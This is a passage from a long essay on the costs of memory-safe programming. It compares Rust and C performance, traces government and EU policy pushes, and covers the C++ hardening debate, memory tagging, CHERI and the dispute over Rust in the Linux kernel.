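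| PageRank (ranks pages by their links) | +40% | +43% |
| Binary search | +26% | +15% |
| Quicksort | +2% | +7% |
| Checking a file of comma-separated data | −13% | −4% |
| Shortest path through a network | −44% | −22% |
| Decoding text | −33% | −48% |

For eight of the 12 programs, at least one Rust version came within 10% of C or beat it on both machines. But speed depended on how the program was written, and the most obvious way of writing matrix multiplication took nearly twice as long.

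Some of the gaps had nothing to do with safety. Turning off bounds checks barely changed the speed of binary search, which was slow because the compiler had chosen an unsuitable instruction. When the researchers prevented that choice, the gap on the AMD machine fell from 26% to 7%. Rust was much faster than C on the shortest-path program because the compiler had made a similarly poor choice for C. Once the researchers corrected it, C was faster than Rust.

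Ownership can also speed programs up, at least in principle. If the compiler knows that two pointers never refer to the same memory, it can keep values in the processor instead of reloading them. Rust's borrowing rule often guarantees this, whereas C programmers have to declare it themselves. In PageRank, the compiler could rule out an overlap in 24% of cases for Rust and 15% for C. In matrix multiplication, however, it could do so in 40% of cases for C and none for Rust, because Rust's guarantee didn't cover the rows inside the outer list.

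Small benchmarks exaggerate the effect of whatever happens in their loops, so larger programs may be a better guide. Li and colleagues compared Linux drivers on real hardware and found Rust mostly within 20% of C. The Rust version of Binder was about 10% slower. Two storage drivers ranged from 61% worse than C to 67% better, depending on the size and number of requests. A network driver was 11 times slower, but only because it still lacked features that the C driver had. Missing features can also make Rust look better, since a driver that does less may run faster. The Rust drivers with a full set of features also took up 1.2 to 2.4 times as much space as the C ones.

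When people write Rust without trying to make it fast, it sometimes runs faster than C and sometimes slower. In *Translating C To Rust* (2024), volunteers translated eight C programs by hand, with no instructions about speed. The researchers timed the translation closest to each original. Five of the eight ran faster than the C, and the worst was about 40% slower. Automatic tools did less well. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), the translated programs, which the researchers had not tried to optimise, took between 16% and 162% longer than the originals.

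Translating C into Rust can slow a program for reasons other than safety. In *Where Does the Performance Go?*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the output of C2Rust, a tool that converts C line by line into Rust that is still full of unsafe code. The translated code was more than 3% slower than C on 12 of 19 tasks, and 62% slower on the worst. They then built a tool that finds the slow parts and has a language model rewrite them according to rules. The rewritten Rust was faster than C on 18 of 41 tasks from other projects.

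So Rust still slows programs down, by less than the rough 10% limit in many cases but by more in others, sometimes much more. This slowdown is easier to fix than that of the tools built to make C safe. SoftBound slowed a program more or less everywhere, and its user could do little about it. A Rust programmer can find the few loops that matter and rewrite them with iterators, or use unsafe code only there. Suppose a loop accounts for 5% of a program's running time in C and takes three times as long in Rust. The whole program then takes 10% longer, and fixing that one loop removes the whole slowdown.

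That fix takes a programmer's time, as does satisfying the compiler in the first place. Rust's designers therefore moved much of the safety tax from running speed to programming effort, rather than abolishing it. Whether this makes the total smaller depends on how much extra work Rust involves. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that Google's Android team has concluded that Rust helps them move faster.

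### Where Rust came from, and who paid

Most of the ideas behind Rust's memory safety are older than the language. Li and colleagues describe ownership as essentially an affine type system, in which a program can use a value at most once. Affine types are related to linear types, which require a program to use a value exactly once and which computer scientists had studied since the late 1980s. Lifetimes resemble the regions in Cyclone, an earlier language whose compiler tracked which region of memory each pointer referred to and rejected code that used the pointer after that region was freed.

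This history complicates Lord's claim that there was no fast and safe language before Rust. Pirelli and Candea made network drivers safe without slowing them down at run time, using types that prove an operation is safe. If a type can only hold numbers from 0 to 255, it can index an array of 256 items without a check. They had to extend Rust and C# to do this, but found that Ada, a much older language, already had the necessary features. Drivers may be an easy case, because they can set aside all their memory at the start and never free it, which rules out using memory after it has been freed. Still, if part of the solution was available in Ada for decades and few people took it up, speed can't have been the only obstacle.

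Rust began as a personal project of Graydon Hoare (not the Tony Hoare of the ALGOL compiler). Slashdot's *How Rust Went From a Side Project*, quoting MIT Technology Review, reports that Hoare, who lived on the 21st floor, came home in 2006 to find that the software in his building's lift had crashed again. He worked for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which began to sponsor the language officially in 2009, according to SUNY Oswego's copy of the Wikipedia article. The designers improved Rust by using it to write Servo, an experimental browser engine.

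Mozilla had good reason to be interested in Rust, since browsers have to be fast and also process untrusted data. Lord cites a Mozilla analysis in which 32 of 34 serious security bugs were memory-related. But Rust took six years of official sponsorship to reach version 1.0, and Mozilla then gave it away. A company adopting Rust in 2016 had to pay for training and new code, but not for the research that had made the language fast.

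Packt Hub reports that Hoare, asked to sum up Rust's history, said "we got lucky" and gave Mozilla's willingness to fund the project for so long as an example. Amazon, Google, Huawei and Microsoft joined Mozilla in setting up the Rust Foundation in 2021, six years after version 1.0. The Rust Foundation (2025) now helps pay for the language's infrastructure and security. Better design did reduce the slowdown from memory safety, but the large companies that benefited became joint sponsors only after somebody else had shown that this was possible.

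## The view that governments and buyers had to push

Rust lowered the cost of memory safety for companies that wanted it, but on this view, most software makers still had too little reason to want it.

### Who pays for a memory bug

Suppose making a product memory-safe would cost a company $5 million. Without that work, memory bugs will cost the company $2 million in urgent patches and lost sales, and its customers $20 million in stolen data, halted work and repairs. The work would prevent $22 million in losses, but the company would be spending $5 million to save itself $2 million, so it leaves the product as it is.

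Economists call the customers' loss an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. If safety costs the maker C, saves the maker S and saves everyone else E, the maker adopts it when C is less than S, but society gains whenever C is less than S + E. Better language design lowers C, though in the example it would have to bring C below $2 million before the company adopted safety on its own. Liability raises S. If the company had to cover a fifth of its customers' losses, safety would save it $6 million, more than the $5 million it costs.

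Watson and colleagues (2025) made this case in *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety*, a column in *Communications of the ACM* by 21 specialists from universities and industry. They called the situation a market failure. They stressed opportunity cost, since engineers working on memory safety aren't building the features that customers ask for. A company that does nothing can also accurately say that it follows industry best practice, because its competitors rely on C and C++ too. Watson and colleagues also suspected moral hazard, meaning that software makers take more risks because the law rarely holds them liable for the damage.

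Customers could change this by paying more for safer products, but they can't tell which products are safer. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) argued in *Back to the Building Blocks* (2024) that customers don't demand better software "because they do not know how to measure it". Counting a product's known vulnerabilities doesn't help much, since a low count may only mean that few people have looked. If a safe router costs $10 more than an unsafe one, the unsafe one's maker can claim to take security just as seriously, and most buyers will choose the cheaper router. Tony Hoare's customers in the 1960s had better information, because their compiler showed them how many errors its checks caught.

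ONCD also thought the wrong people were carrying the responsibility. It had rested mainly with the security chief of the company using the software, who often has no say in which software the company buys.

Supporters of this view also point to how long the problem has lasted. The White House listed five notorious attacks and flaws that stemmed from memory bugs, from the Morris worm of 1988 to an exploit called Blastpass in 2023. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because for kernels and browsers the drawbacks of safety may have outweighed its benefits for everyone until a language like Rust existed. Programs that didn't need C's speed are better evidence, because they stayed in C too. One example is the small web server that barely slowed down in Cyclone.

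The market can also keep the cost of safety high. In CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), security agencies from five countries noted that hiring managers want graduates who can work on existing C and C++ code. Universities respond to that demand, and few professors have time to master a new language and rewrite their courses. Companies then struggle to find programmers who know a memory-safe language, which gives them another reason to stay with C. A push from outside could therefore lower the cost term C in the formula as well as raising S.

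The agencies told software makers that memory-safe languages would benefit the makers themselves, with fewer emergency releases and fewer occasions when senior developers have to drop their work to chase a bug. This fits awkwardly with the claim that makers need a push, because if the savings exceed the cost, a company that calculated them correctly would switch on its own. Both claims can be true if the costs come now and the savings arrive years later in another department's budget. In that case, part of the problem is short-sighted management, which is easier to fix than an externality. The agencies seem to have agreed, because they called memory unsafety "fundamentally a business strategy problem" and wanted chief executives to deal with it.

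The externality argument is also weaker for a firm that runs its own programs, as Hoare's customers did, than for one that sells a cheap device and has no further contact with the buyer.

### What the agencies asked for

The NSA issued its guidance sheet, *Software Memory Safety*, in November 2022 and revised it the following April. The agency advised organisations "to consider making a strategic shift" away from C and C++ "when possible", but set no deadline and asked for no reports. It acknowledged that memory safety "can be costly in performance and flexibility" and that changing a mature organisation's programming language "is not trivial". It also recommended keeping the usual defences, such as address randomisation, even after a switch.

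Lord suggested in his post that software makers publish a memory safety roadmap, a plan for how and when they will remove memory bugs from their products. In December 2023 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and five agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom expanded the suggestion into a full guide. They said a roadmap should set dated phases of work and a date after which the company will write all new code in a memory-safe language. It should also cover staff training and how the company will handle C and C++ libraries it gets from others. Companies should update the plan regularly in public and label every vulnerability they disclose with the type of mistake behind it.

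The date for new code matters most, because old code holds a limited number of memory bugs, and a company that stops writing unsafe code stops adding to them. The labels let buyers see how many of a company's flaws are memory bugs, which outsiders can't otherwise know.

"No MSL transition will be free," the agencies wrote, where MSL means memory-safe language. They expected the change to take years and significant investment, partly offset by savings from having fewer bugs. They were less worried about speed than the NSA had been a year earlier, and called the effect of garbage collection on modern hardware "negligible", except in constrained devices and systems with strict timing. The two judgements are not quite comparable, since the NSA's earlier one also counted bounds checks, but the NSA signed both. The agencies only "strongly encouraged" companies to follow the guide.

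ONCD's report, published in February 2024, came from the most prominent source and was addressed mainly to engineers. ONCD wrote that dozens of memory-safe languages "can – and should – be used", and that using them is in most cases the most efficient way to make software substantially more secure. It acknowledged that rewriting old code is hard and suggested starting with the riskiest parts, but gave no estimate of the cost.

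ONCD discussed spacecraft at length as an exception. Their software has to work closely with the hardware, produce results at predictable times, and avoid interruptions from a garbage collector. C and C++ were the most widely used languages that met these requirements. Rust did too, but ONCD said it "has not yet been proven in space systems" and needed better tools, trained engineers and examples of successful use. In the meantime, ONCD suggested exploring protection built into the processor. Its doubt was about Rust's track record, which only early adopters can supply, rather than its speed.

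The report also gives a reason not to expect too much from memory-safe languages. ONCD used Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 that exposed computer systems around the world, to show how hard it is to measure software security. The flaw was in a library written in Java, which is memory-safe.

The report did not require companies to do anything. The White House mentioned one related requirement, which was that congressional committees had told ONCD to brief them on memory safety. In June 2024, CISA and its partners published a study of open-source software, which Friedman (2024), in *CISA, partners release findings from investigation into memory safety code risks*, described as a starting point for companies planning how to handle code written by others.

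CISA and the FBI used much stronger language in *Product Security Bad Practices*, published on 16 October 2024 according to Inside Privacy. They wrote that starting a new product line in C or C++ for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, when a memory-safe alternative was readily available "is dangerous and significantly elevates risk to national security". They used the same words about any existing product in an unsafe language whose maker had not published a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026, but exempted products whose support would end before 2030.

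The same document is explicitly non-binding and "imposes no requirement" on companies to avoid the practices. Companies could also follow it without changing language, since CISA and the FBI would accept hardware that prevents memory bugs.

Calling a practice dangerous could still have legal consequences. According to *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* (Livesay, 2025), the guide was controversial, and some people in the industry saw it as a possible starting point for making software companies liable for flaws in their products. A court deciding whether a company was careless asks what a reasonable company would have done, and a customer's lawyer could produce a government warning against exactly what the company did.

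According to CISA (2025), the agencies published a second version on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office, after receiving 78 public comments. They removed the date from the warning, so that lacking a roadmap was now dangerous at any time, and moved the deadline to their recommendations, changing it to the end of 2025. CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) also acknowledges that "significant time and resources must be invested" in changing languages. A company could start by writing new components in a safe language and protecting the old ones with compiler or hardware checks, then rewrite the riskiest parts over time.

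The push continued under the new administration. In February 2025 CISA and the FBI issued an alert about buffer overflows, which Livesay (2025) covered in *CISA, FBI publish secure by design alert on memory safety*. In June the NSA (2025) and CISA released a joint guide, *Memory Safe Languages*, on the obstacles to adoption and how to overcome them. CPO Magazine reported that the agencies expected many organisations to need substantial up-front investment in tools, training and restructuring code, probably with savings later. The agencies also warned of a loss of speed where safe and unsafe components have to communicate. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA and CISA Urge Adoption of Memory Safe Languages for Safety* notes that they suggested alternatives, such as hardware protection, where a full transition isn't feasible.

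None of these documents prescribed a language or required software makers to do anything, but the agencies changed which drawbacks they emphasised. In 2022 the NSA put lost speed and flexibility first, while by 2025 the agencies were writing mostly about the money and time needed for people, tools and old code. This fits the claim that Rust had replaced much of the loss of speed with extra programming effort, though the agencies may also have become more practised at making their case.

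### A standard that buyers could demand

Even a government that wanted to require memory safety would have had trouble writing the rule. If a ministry buying routers required software written in Rust, it would exclude products written in Java or Go, as well as C programs running on hardware that catches every memory error. It would still accept a Rust program that is full of unsafe code and relies on C libraries. If the ministry asked for "memory-safe" routers instead, each bidder could decide what that meant.

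Watson and colleagues wanted a standard that would define memory safety without favouring any technology. They distinguished strong protection, which prevents a broad range of memory errors or attacks every time, from protection that works only with some probability or against some attacks. Address randomisation is of the weaker kind. They counted four approaches as strong:

- memory-safe languages, leaving out any code written in their unsafe parts;
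- mathematical proof that a program has no memory errors;
- hardware that reliably detects memory errors as the program runs;
- dividing software into isolated compartments, so that an attacker who takes over one of them gains little.

The standard would have several levels, so makers of existing products could start with the weaker protections and move up. It would also give separate guidance for new and old systems.

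With such a standard, a buyer could name a level in a contract and an auditor could check it. Insurers could charge less for safer software. A legislature could make companies liable for flaws but protect those that met the standard from lawsuits. One example policy from Watson and colleagues calls for a smartphone's operating system and network-facing apps to have partial protection within five years and strong protection within 15. Another would require strong memory safety in all wireless access points and cars shipped after 2034.

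They did not expect quick results. In their timeline, nearly all new security-critical systems adopt strong protection by the end of 2037, and ordinary new products do so in the decade after that. The timeline assumes that regulators, insurers and buyers all push for adoption. They left others to analyze in detail which measures would work best.

Watson is one of the researchers behind CHERI, a processor design that protects C and C++ programs, so a technology-neutral standard would help his project compete with Rust. That is a reason to read the proposal with some care, but the problem of the ministry's routers is real regardless of who raises it. It is also probably easier to solve than measuring software quality in general. An auditor can check which language a product uses, how much of its code is unsafe and which C libraries it contains, but nobody knows how to count undiscovered bugs.

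A standard would help only buyers who already care about safety. It would not make a company pay for harm to people who never chose its product, such as patients whose hospital bought it.

Governments can also pay part of the cost. CISA and its partners described a British programme that combined £70 million of public money with £117 million from industry to develop CHERI, and led the chip designer Arm to ship a prototype in January 2022. Such funding lowers C in the earlier formula for everybody without requiring anyone to act.

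### Washington after January 2025

The US government's one binding tool was its own purchasing. After President Biden's 2021 executive order, companies selling software to federal agencies had to declare that they followed secure development practices, but they did not have to commit to any particular language. In June 2025 President Trump cancelled a plan, made in the last days of Biden's term, to have companies send CISA evidence for their declarations. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for.

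The voluntary effort weakened too. Lord and his colleague Lauren Zabierek had helped lead Secure by Design, CISA's campaign to persuade companies to build security into their products, and about 300 firms had signed its pledge. Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reports that both announced their departure in April 2025, leaving the campaign's future uncertain. CISA told Cybersecurity Dive that its approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles. Someone familiar with the campaign predicted that CISA might renew the pledge but give it so few resources that it would effectively end.

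CISA lost about a third of its staff between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Trump had proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs, though the acting director planned to hire more than 300 people for the most important roles. The agency had no permanent director. Security Management's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes* quotes a report saying that observers across the political spectrum considered CISA "significantly diminished" even in its core work. Axios noted that some experts had doubted the agency's effectiveness before the cuts.

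So when the CISA and FBI deadline for roadmaps arrived, no company was legally required to meet it, and CISA had fewer people to follow up with companies that missed it. The administration was also turning its attention to finding and repairing flaws. In May 2026 it was drafting an executive order on AI security that would direct CISA to help the Treasury set up a clearing house for vulnerabilities, because officials feared that new AI models would make hacking much easier. A clearing house can speed up repairs, but it doesn't stop programmers from writing new memory bugs.

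### What European law requires

The European Union has passed laws that do bind software makers. The Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force on 10 December 2024, covers most products sold in the EU with software that can connect to a device or network, wherever the maker is based. Cars, medical devices and a few other products have their own rules.

Its duties take effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, and to send a fuller notice within 72 hours. These reporting rules also cover products already on sale. From 11 December 2027, makers must assess the security risks of new products, release them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The maximum fine for breaking the main security requirements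 is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act requires makers to use appropriate techniques to limit the damage from an attack, but it does not prescribe a language or require memory safety. A company could comply using C and the hardening that compilers already offer, and for most products the maker can judge its own compliance. A use-after-free that nobody has found is not a known vulnerability, so a company may lawfully sell a product that contains one. But if someone finds the bug while the company still supports the product, the company has to fix it, and if attackers exploited it first, the company also has to report it. Memory bugs therefore cost makers more than they used to, which gives makers a reason to prevent them.

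The EU's new Product Liability Directive also moves some of the customers' losses to the maker. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to show that the maker was careless. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. The maker owes the injured person the same amount even if a hacker also contributed to the harm.

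Like the Act, the directive exempts open-source software developed outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its product is responsible for the result. This matters for memory safety because much commercial software depends on open-source C libraries, including OpenSSL, which contained the Heartbleed bug.

The directive leaves out much of the harm that memory bugs do. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. A hospital whose patient records were stolen through a bug like Heartbleed could not claim under it. The patients could not claim for the theft itself either, because the directive does not count leaked data as damage, though they might have a case under data protection law.

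## The view that C and C++ can be kept and made safer

A company can comply with the Cyber Resilience Act using C and good hardening, and defenders of C and C++ think many companies should. Their first argument is that so much code already exists in these languages. Google alone has about a billion lines of C++, with some ten million pointer declarations, according to slides by Google (2025). A safer compiler or library can make all of that code safer at the next build, while a new language protects only the code somebody writes or rewrites in it.

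Defenders also object to the burden of using two languages. A project that adds Rust to its C++ needs two sets of tools, and some of its programmers can no longer read all of its code. These problems last as long as the project uses both languages, which could be decades. If hardening stops most attacks and hardly slows programs down, the extra safety from switching may not be worth the trouble.

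### Stroustrup's replies

Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, has answered the US government twice. His first answer, *A call to action* (Stroustrup, 2022), came in December 2022, a few weeks after the NSA's guidance sheet, and urged the C++ standards committee to take safety seriously. Slashdot's *Rust Safety Is Not Superior To C++, Bjarne Stroustrup Says* reports that he didn't consider any of the NSA's "safe" languages superior to C++ for the range of uses he cares about. He pointed to the C++ Core Guidelines, rules for modern C++ that aim to let tools guarantee a program's safety before it runs.

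After the 2024 White House report, Bjarne Stroustrup, the creator of C++, said he was surprised that its writers seemed "oblivious of the strengths of contemporary C++", according to Slashdot's *C++ Creator Rebuts White House Warning*. Krill, the InfoWorld journalist he was replying to, also quotes him on those strengths. Stroustrup said that good C++ programmers don't write "conventional C-style pointer messes" and instead use containers that store their own length and objects that free their memory automatically when they go out of scope.

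That second habit is close to Rust's ownership, but the C++ compiler doesn't check that nobody uses the memory afterwards:

```cpp
auto s = std::make_unique<Session>();  // s owns the block
Session *old = s.get();                // plain pointer to the same block
s.reset();                             // frees the block
old->on_close();                       // compiles, but uses freed memory
```

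Stroustrup also conceded, "Of the billions of lines of C++, few completely follow modern guidelines," as quoted in CppDepend's *C++ creator rebuts White House warning, but there’s no smoke without fire*. The White House was worried about the C++ that people actually write, so his description of good C++ doesn't really answer that concern. But his concession suggests a remedy other than Rust, which is to have the compiler enforce those guidelines.

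### Profiles and Safe C++

Stroustrup proposes to make C++ safer with profiles, which are named sets of rules that a programmer can switch on for a piece of code. The compiler then rejects code that breaks the rules and adds run-time checks where the rules require them. A bounds profile, for example, might ban arithmetic on plain pointers, so that programmers have to use containers that can check an index. Code without a profile compiles as before.

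Sean Baxter, who wrote the experimental C++ compiler Circle, wanted something much closer to Rust. *Safe C++* (Baxter and Mazakas, 2024) proposed an optional safe mode for the language. Code in this mode would get the same guarantees as Rust, including protection against data races, while existing code would keep working as before (Techzine, *C++ opts for Profiles and leaves Safe C++ behind*). Ordinary C++ functions don't state lifetimes, so safe code would have needed new libraries or wrappers around the old ones.

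The committee's safety group preferred profiles to Safe C++ in a poll, with 19 for profiles, nine for Safe C++, 11 for both and six neutral, according to Briefly's *Safe C++ proposal for memory safety flames out*, a digest of an InfoWorld report. Committee members worried that Safe C++ would require a fundamental redesign and a hard migration. In June 2025 Baxter confirmed that "Safe C++ is not being continued", according to Slashdot's *C++ Committee Prioritizes 'Profiles' Over Rust-Style Safety Model Proposal*.

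One argument for profiles was that they could be ready for C++26, the next version of the standard, but they weren't. The safety group decided only in June 2026 to write a specification for them, aimed at C++29. Baxter could fairly say that the committee turned down a detailed design in favour of one that was expected to be quicker but has so far taken longer than promised. His own design might have taken even longer.

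In *C++26 is done!* (2026), the committee veteran Herb Sutter lists two safety improvements in C++26 that programmers get by recompiling their old code. Reading a local variable before giving it a value is no longer undefined behaviour, and a hardened standard library checks bounds in dozens of common operations. C++26 also adds contracts, which are conditions written by a function's author that the program can check when it calls the function or returns from it.

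In 2026, C++26 failed its final ballot of national standards bodies, mostly because of contracts. Every earlier final ballot on a new C++ standard had been unanimous. One complaint was that whoever builds a program can choose to have it ignore contracts. *C++26 is done (again)!* (Sutter, 2026) reports that in November the committee voted 111 to 9 to keep contracts and added a label that makes a particular check impossible to skip. The revised standard now faces a second ballot.

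### Undefined behaviour

In *Memory Safety is a Red Herring*, Steve Klabnik, co-author of the Rust Project's textbook, says he thinks arguments about which languages are "memory safe" miss a bigger distinction. In some languages undefined behaviour can arise anywhere in a program, and in others only in clearly marked parts of the code. Klabnik considers memory safety necessary but not sufficient for limiting undefined behaviour in this way.

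Undefined behaviour is worse than an ordinary wrong answer because compilers may assume that it never happens. Suppose a C function reads through a pointer and then checks whether the pointer is null. Reading through a null pointer is undefined, so the compiler may assume the pointer is not null and leave the check out of the compiled program.

Other languages limit the damage from a data race. Klabnik writes that if two threads in a Go program add to the same counter without coordinating, the result may be 998 instead of 1,000, whereas in C++ the behavior of the whole program is undefined. He later added that he had understated the danger in Go, where some races can do serious harm. His distinction also addresses how the agencies can call Python memory-safe when much Python code is a thin layer over C. Every safe language depends on something unsafe, and Klabnik asks whether programmers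 can see where the boundary lies.

By this test, C++ with profiles would still not count as memory-safe as long as programmers have to opt in. If the compiler enforced profiles everywhere and made programmers mark each exception, C++ would be much more like Rust. Klabnik doubts that a language can become memory-safe by default without breaking old code, but he considers improving C++ within that limit worthwhile harm reduction. The committee seems to accept his diagnosis. In June 2026 it adopted a complete catalogue of the undefined behaviour in C++, and it plans to go through the cases one by one for C++29.

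### What hardening catches

None of this helps until compilers support it, but much of the hardening already exists. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes the largest test, in which Google switched on bounds checks in the C++ standard library across its server software, including important parts of Search, Gmail and YouTube. The average slowdown was 0.30%. At that rate, the imaginary company with 100,000 servers would need 300 more, which would cost $1.5 million a year, or the pay of six engineers.

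The checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, and Google expects them to prevent 1,000 to 2,000 new ones a year. Crashes caused by illegal memory accesses fell by 30%. According to a later article that Sutter quotes, only five services opted out entirely, and programmers used the unchecked form of access in only seven places. The rollout still required more than a year of testing, hundreds of bug fixes beforehand and several months of gradual release.

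SoftBound's average slowdown was 67%, more than 200 times as much. One reason for the difference is that SoftBound tracked the limits of every pointer, while the hardened library checks only containers that already store their length:

```cpp
std::vector<char> name(8);
name[8] = 'x';            // checked: the program stops
char *p = name.data();
p[8] = 'x';               // plain pointer, so no check
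```

Google's modern C++ uses these containers heavily. An old program that mostly uses plain pointers would probably slow down even less, but only because the library would check less of it.

The checks also don't prevent use-after-free. Out-of-bounds errors made up 40% of the memory-safety exploits that Project Zero tracked in real attacks over about a decade, so even perfect bounds checks would have left around half or more. Google says that C++ "will not become fully memory-safe", and it is also moving new code to memory-safe languages.

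Apple has gone further with WebKit, the engine behind its Safari browser. Its engineers applied strict rules to about four million lines of C++, much as profiles would, and reported that the current rules would have prevented most past exploits. That is impressive, but past exploits are an easy test because attackers look for bugs that a new defence doesn't cover.

The second kind of hardening, memory tagging, needs processor support. The memory manager gives each block a secret tag and puts the same tag in the pointer to it, and the processor compares the two on every access. When the program frees a block and reuses it, the block gets a new tag, so using the old pointer causes a mismatch and stops the program. Arm published this design in 2019. It stores a four-bit tag for every 16 bytes, which takes about 3% of the memory it covers and allows only 16 different tags. A stray pointer may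 therefore match by chance, though an attacker who guesses wrong crashes the program.

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains why the company thought Arm's first version of memory tagging was too weak. One mode reported errors late, which left attackers a short time to act, and the processor didn't check accesses to untagged memory such as global variables. Apple worked with Arm on a stricter version and built it into the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in 2025, where it is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other processes. To limit tag checks, Apple's memory managers separate data by type and use tags only to protect smaller blocks within each type.

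Apple says Memory Integrity Enforcement has a minimal effect on speed, but gives no percentage. It set aside chip area, processor speed and memory for the feature. Apple's own attack team tried to rebuild past exploit chains against it, swapping in new bugs where the old ones failed, and could not restore any of them. However, Tsai's *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* reports that in 2026 researchers at Calif showed Apple a working attack on a Mac's kernel with the protection switched on.

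CHERI, the processor design that Watson works on, replaces each 64-bit pointer with a 128-bit "capability" that also holds the limits of the memory block and what the program may do with it. The processor refuses every access outside those limits, so none can succeed by chance, and a hidden bit stops attackers from forging a capability out of ordinary data. But capabilities take up more memory, especially in programs that store many pointers. An item in the earlier linked list would grow from 16 bytes to 32, as it did with fat pointers. Companies would also need new chips and recompiled software.

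The two C bugs described earlier, the nine-letter name and the freed session, show how much the defences differ.

| Defence | Name overwrites `is_admin` | Message fills a freed session | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened C++ library | Missed, because the code uses a plain array | Missed | 0.3% slowdown at Google |
| Memory tagging | Missed, because the whole account has one tag | Stopped, unless the tags happen to match | New chips and memory for tags |
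| CHERI | Missed by default, because the limits are those of the whole account | Stopped only if software cancels old capabilities before reusing the block | New chips and bigger pointers |
| Safe Rust | Stopped by a bounds check | Rejected by the compiler | Programming effort and some slowdown |

The first column slightly overstates Rust's advantage, because overflows that stay inside one block are extremely rare, according to Apple, and even fewer of them lead to a full exploit. Hamed Okhravi joined Watson in calling for a memory safety standard. MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025) reports that he described some software-only defences, which his own laboratory had helped develop, as "only a partial solution", useful for old systems during the move to safer languages. That move will probably take decades, so even a partial solution could prevent many attacks.

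### A second language in the Linux kernel

Linux developers have argued more about the burden of a second language than about slowdowns. In April 2025 the kernel had about 34 million lines of C and only 25,000 of Rust, according to Slashdot's *Rust in Linux's Kernel 'is No Longer Experimental'*. By then this small amount of Rust had caused a serious quarrel, which Corbet (2025) recounts in *Resistance to Rust abstractions for DMA mapping*.

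Device drivers need direct memory access (DMA), which lets a disk or network card move data to and from memory without involving the main processor. In January 2025 Abdiel Janulgue proposed a small Rust wrapper that would let Rust drivers use the Linux kernel's C code for DMA. Christoph Hellwig, who does much of the work on that code, replied, "No rust code in kernel/dma, please," although the patch didn't put any there. He then said that Rust developers should keep such wrappers in their own drivers, and that he had no interest in maintaining code in several languages. He stressed that he would object to any second language, because it would make Linux "impossible to maintain".

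Danilo Krummrich answered that the Rust developers had written a single wrapper for all Rust drivers and would maintain it themselves. If each driver had its own copy, someone would have to fix every copy whenever the C code changed. Hellwig still refused.

In the comments on Corbet's article, readers debated whether the wrapper would add to Hellwig's work. Kernel policy allowed C developers to break Rust code and leave the repair to others, so in theory it would not. But one reader replied that a kernel that doesn't build can't be released, so in practice a change to the C code would have to wait until somebody had fixed the Rust. A developer who changes an internal interface normally also updates all the code that uses it, and one who doesn't know Rust can't do that alone.

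There was some evidence for this objection. Jason Gunthorpe pointed out that a Rust build problem had delayed one set of changes, though Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases, blamed a tooling issue that people had missed over the holidays. The objectors seem right that a second language adds lasting maintenance work, but one delay doesn't show that it makes Linux impossible to maintain.

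Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and decides what goes into it, settled on a compromise. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News*, maintainers didn't have to accept Rust patches, but they couldn't stop Rust code elsewhere from using their C interfaces.

At their annual summit in December 2025, the Linux kernel's senior maintainers ended Rust's status as an experiment. *Leading items* (2025), from the Linux news site LWN, reported that the amount of Rust in the kernel had grown fivefold in a year and that millions of Android devices were running some of it. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, said his part of the kernel was about a year away from refusing new drivers written in C. But he thought the core of the kernel shouldn't depend on Rust for another year or two, and another developer wanted to confine Rust to well-supported types of processor. Miguel Ojeda, who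 leads the Rust work, wrote in the patch that made the decision official that "Rust is here to stay", but he also admitted that it didn't yet work with every configuration and set of tools (Ojeda, *rust*, 2025).

Ojeda told the summit that Rust had brought in new developers and maintainers, a benefit that Hellwig leaves out of his objection. Nobody seems to have reopened the decision since.

### What would settle the dispute

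A few days after the summit, Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh (2025), announced the first CVE for Rust code in the kernel, a bug that could only cause a crash. On the same day the kernel team issued 159 CVEs for C code. These counts don't show that Rust is better, because the kernel had so little of it. If the kernel had 100,000 lines of Rust by then, the day's figures come to ten flaws per million lines for Rust and fewer than five for C. A single bug can't establish a rate, so this doesn't show that Rust is worse.

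A fair test would compare vulnerability density, the number of known vulnerabilities per million lines of code, in hardened C++ and in Rust. The two bodies of code would have to be about the same age, do similar jobs and attract equally determined bug hunters. Researchers would also have to separate flaws that an attacker can exploit from those that hardening turns into a crash, because otherwise the comparison would miss the benefit of the C++ checks. Google's Android team has published densities for Rust and for C and C++, but testing the defenders' claim would require figures for C++ with all the available checks switched on.

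The size of the gap in vulnerability rates between hardened C++ and Rust matters as much as its direction. Suppose a company writes a million lines of new code a year. If hardened C++ had ten vulnerabilities per million lines and Rust had one, switching to Rust would prevent nine a year, and the company could reasonably decide to keep its current programmers and tools. If hardened C++ had 300, staying with C++ would be much harder to justify.

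The Linux kernel could supply some of the evidence, at least for C, because it now has C and Rust versions of the Binder driver that do the same job. One driver won't be enough, though, because at 300 vulnerabilities per million lines, a 10,000-line driver would contain about three, and a difference that small could easily be luck. Researchers would need dozens of such pairs and several years of people attacking both versions.

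## What memory-safe code costs to write and maintain in Android

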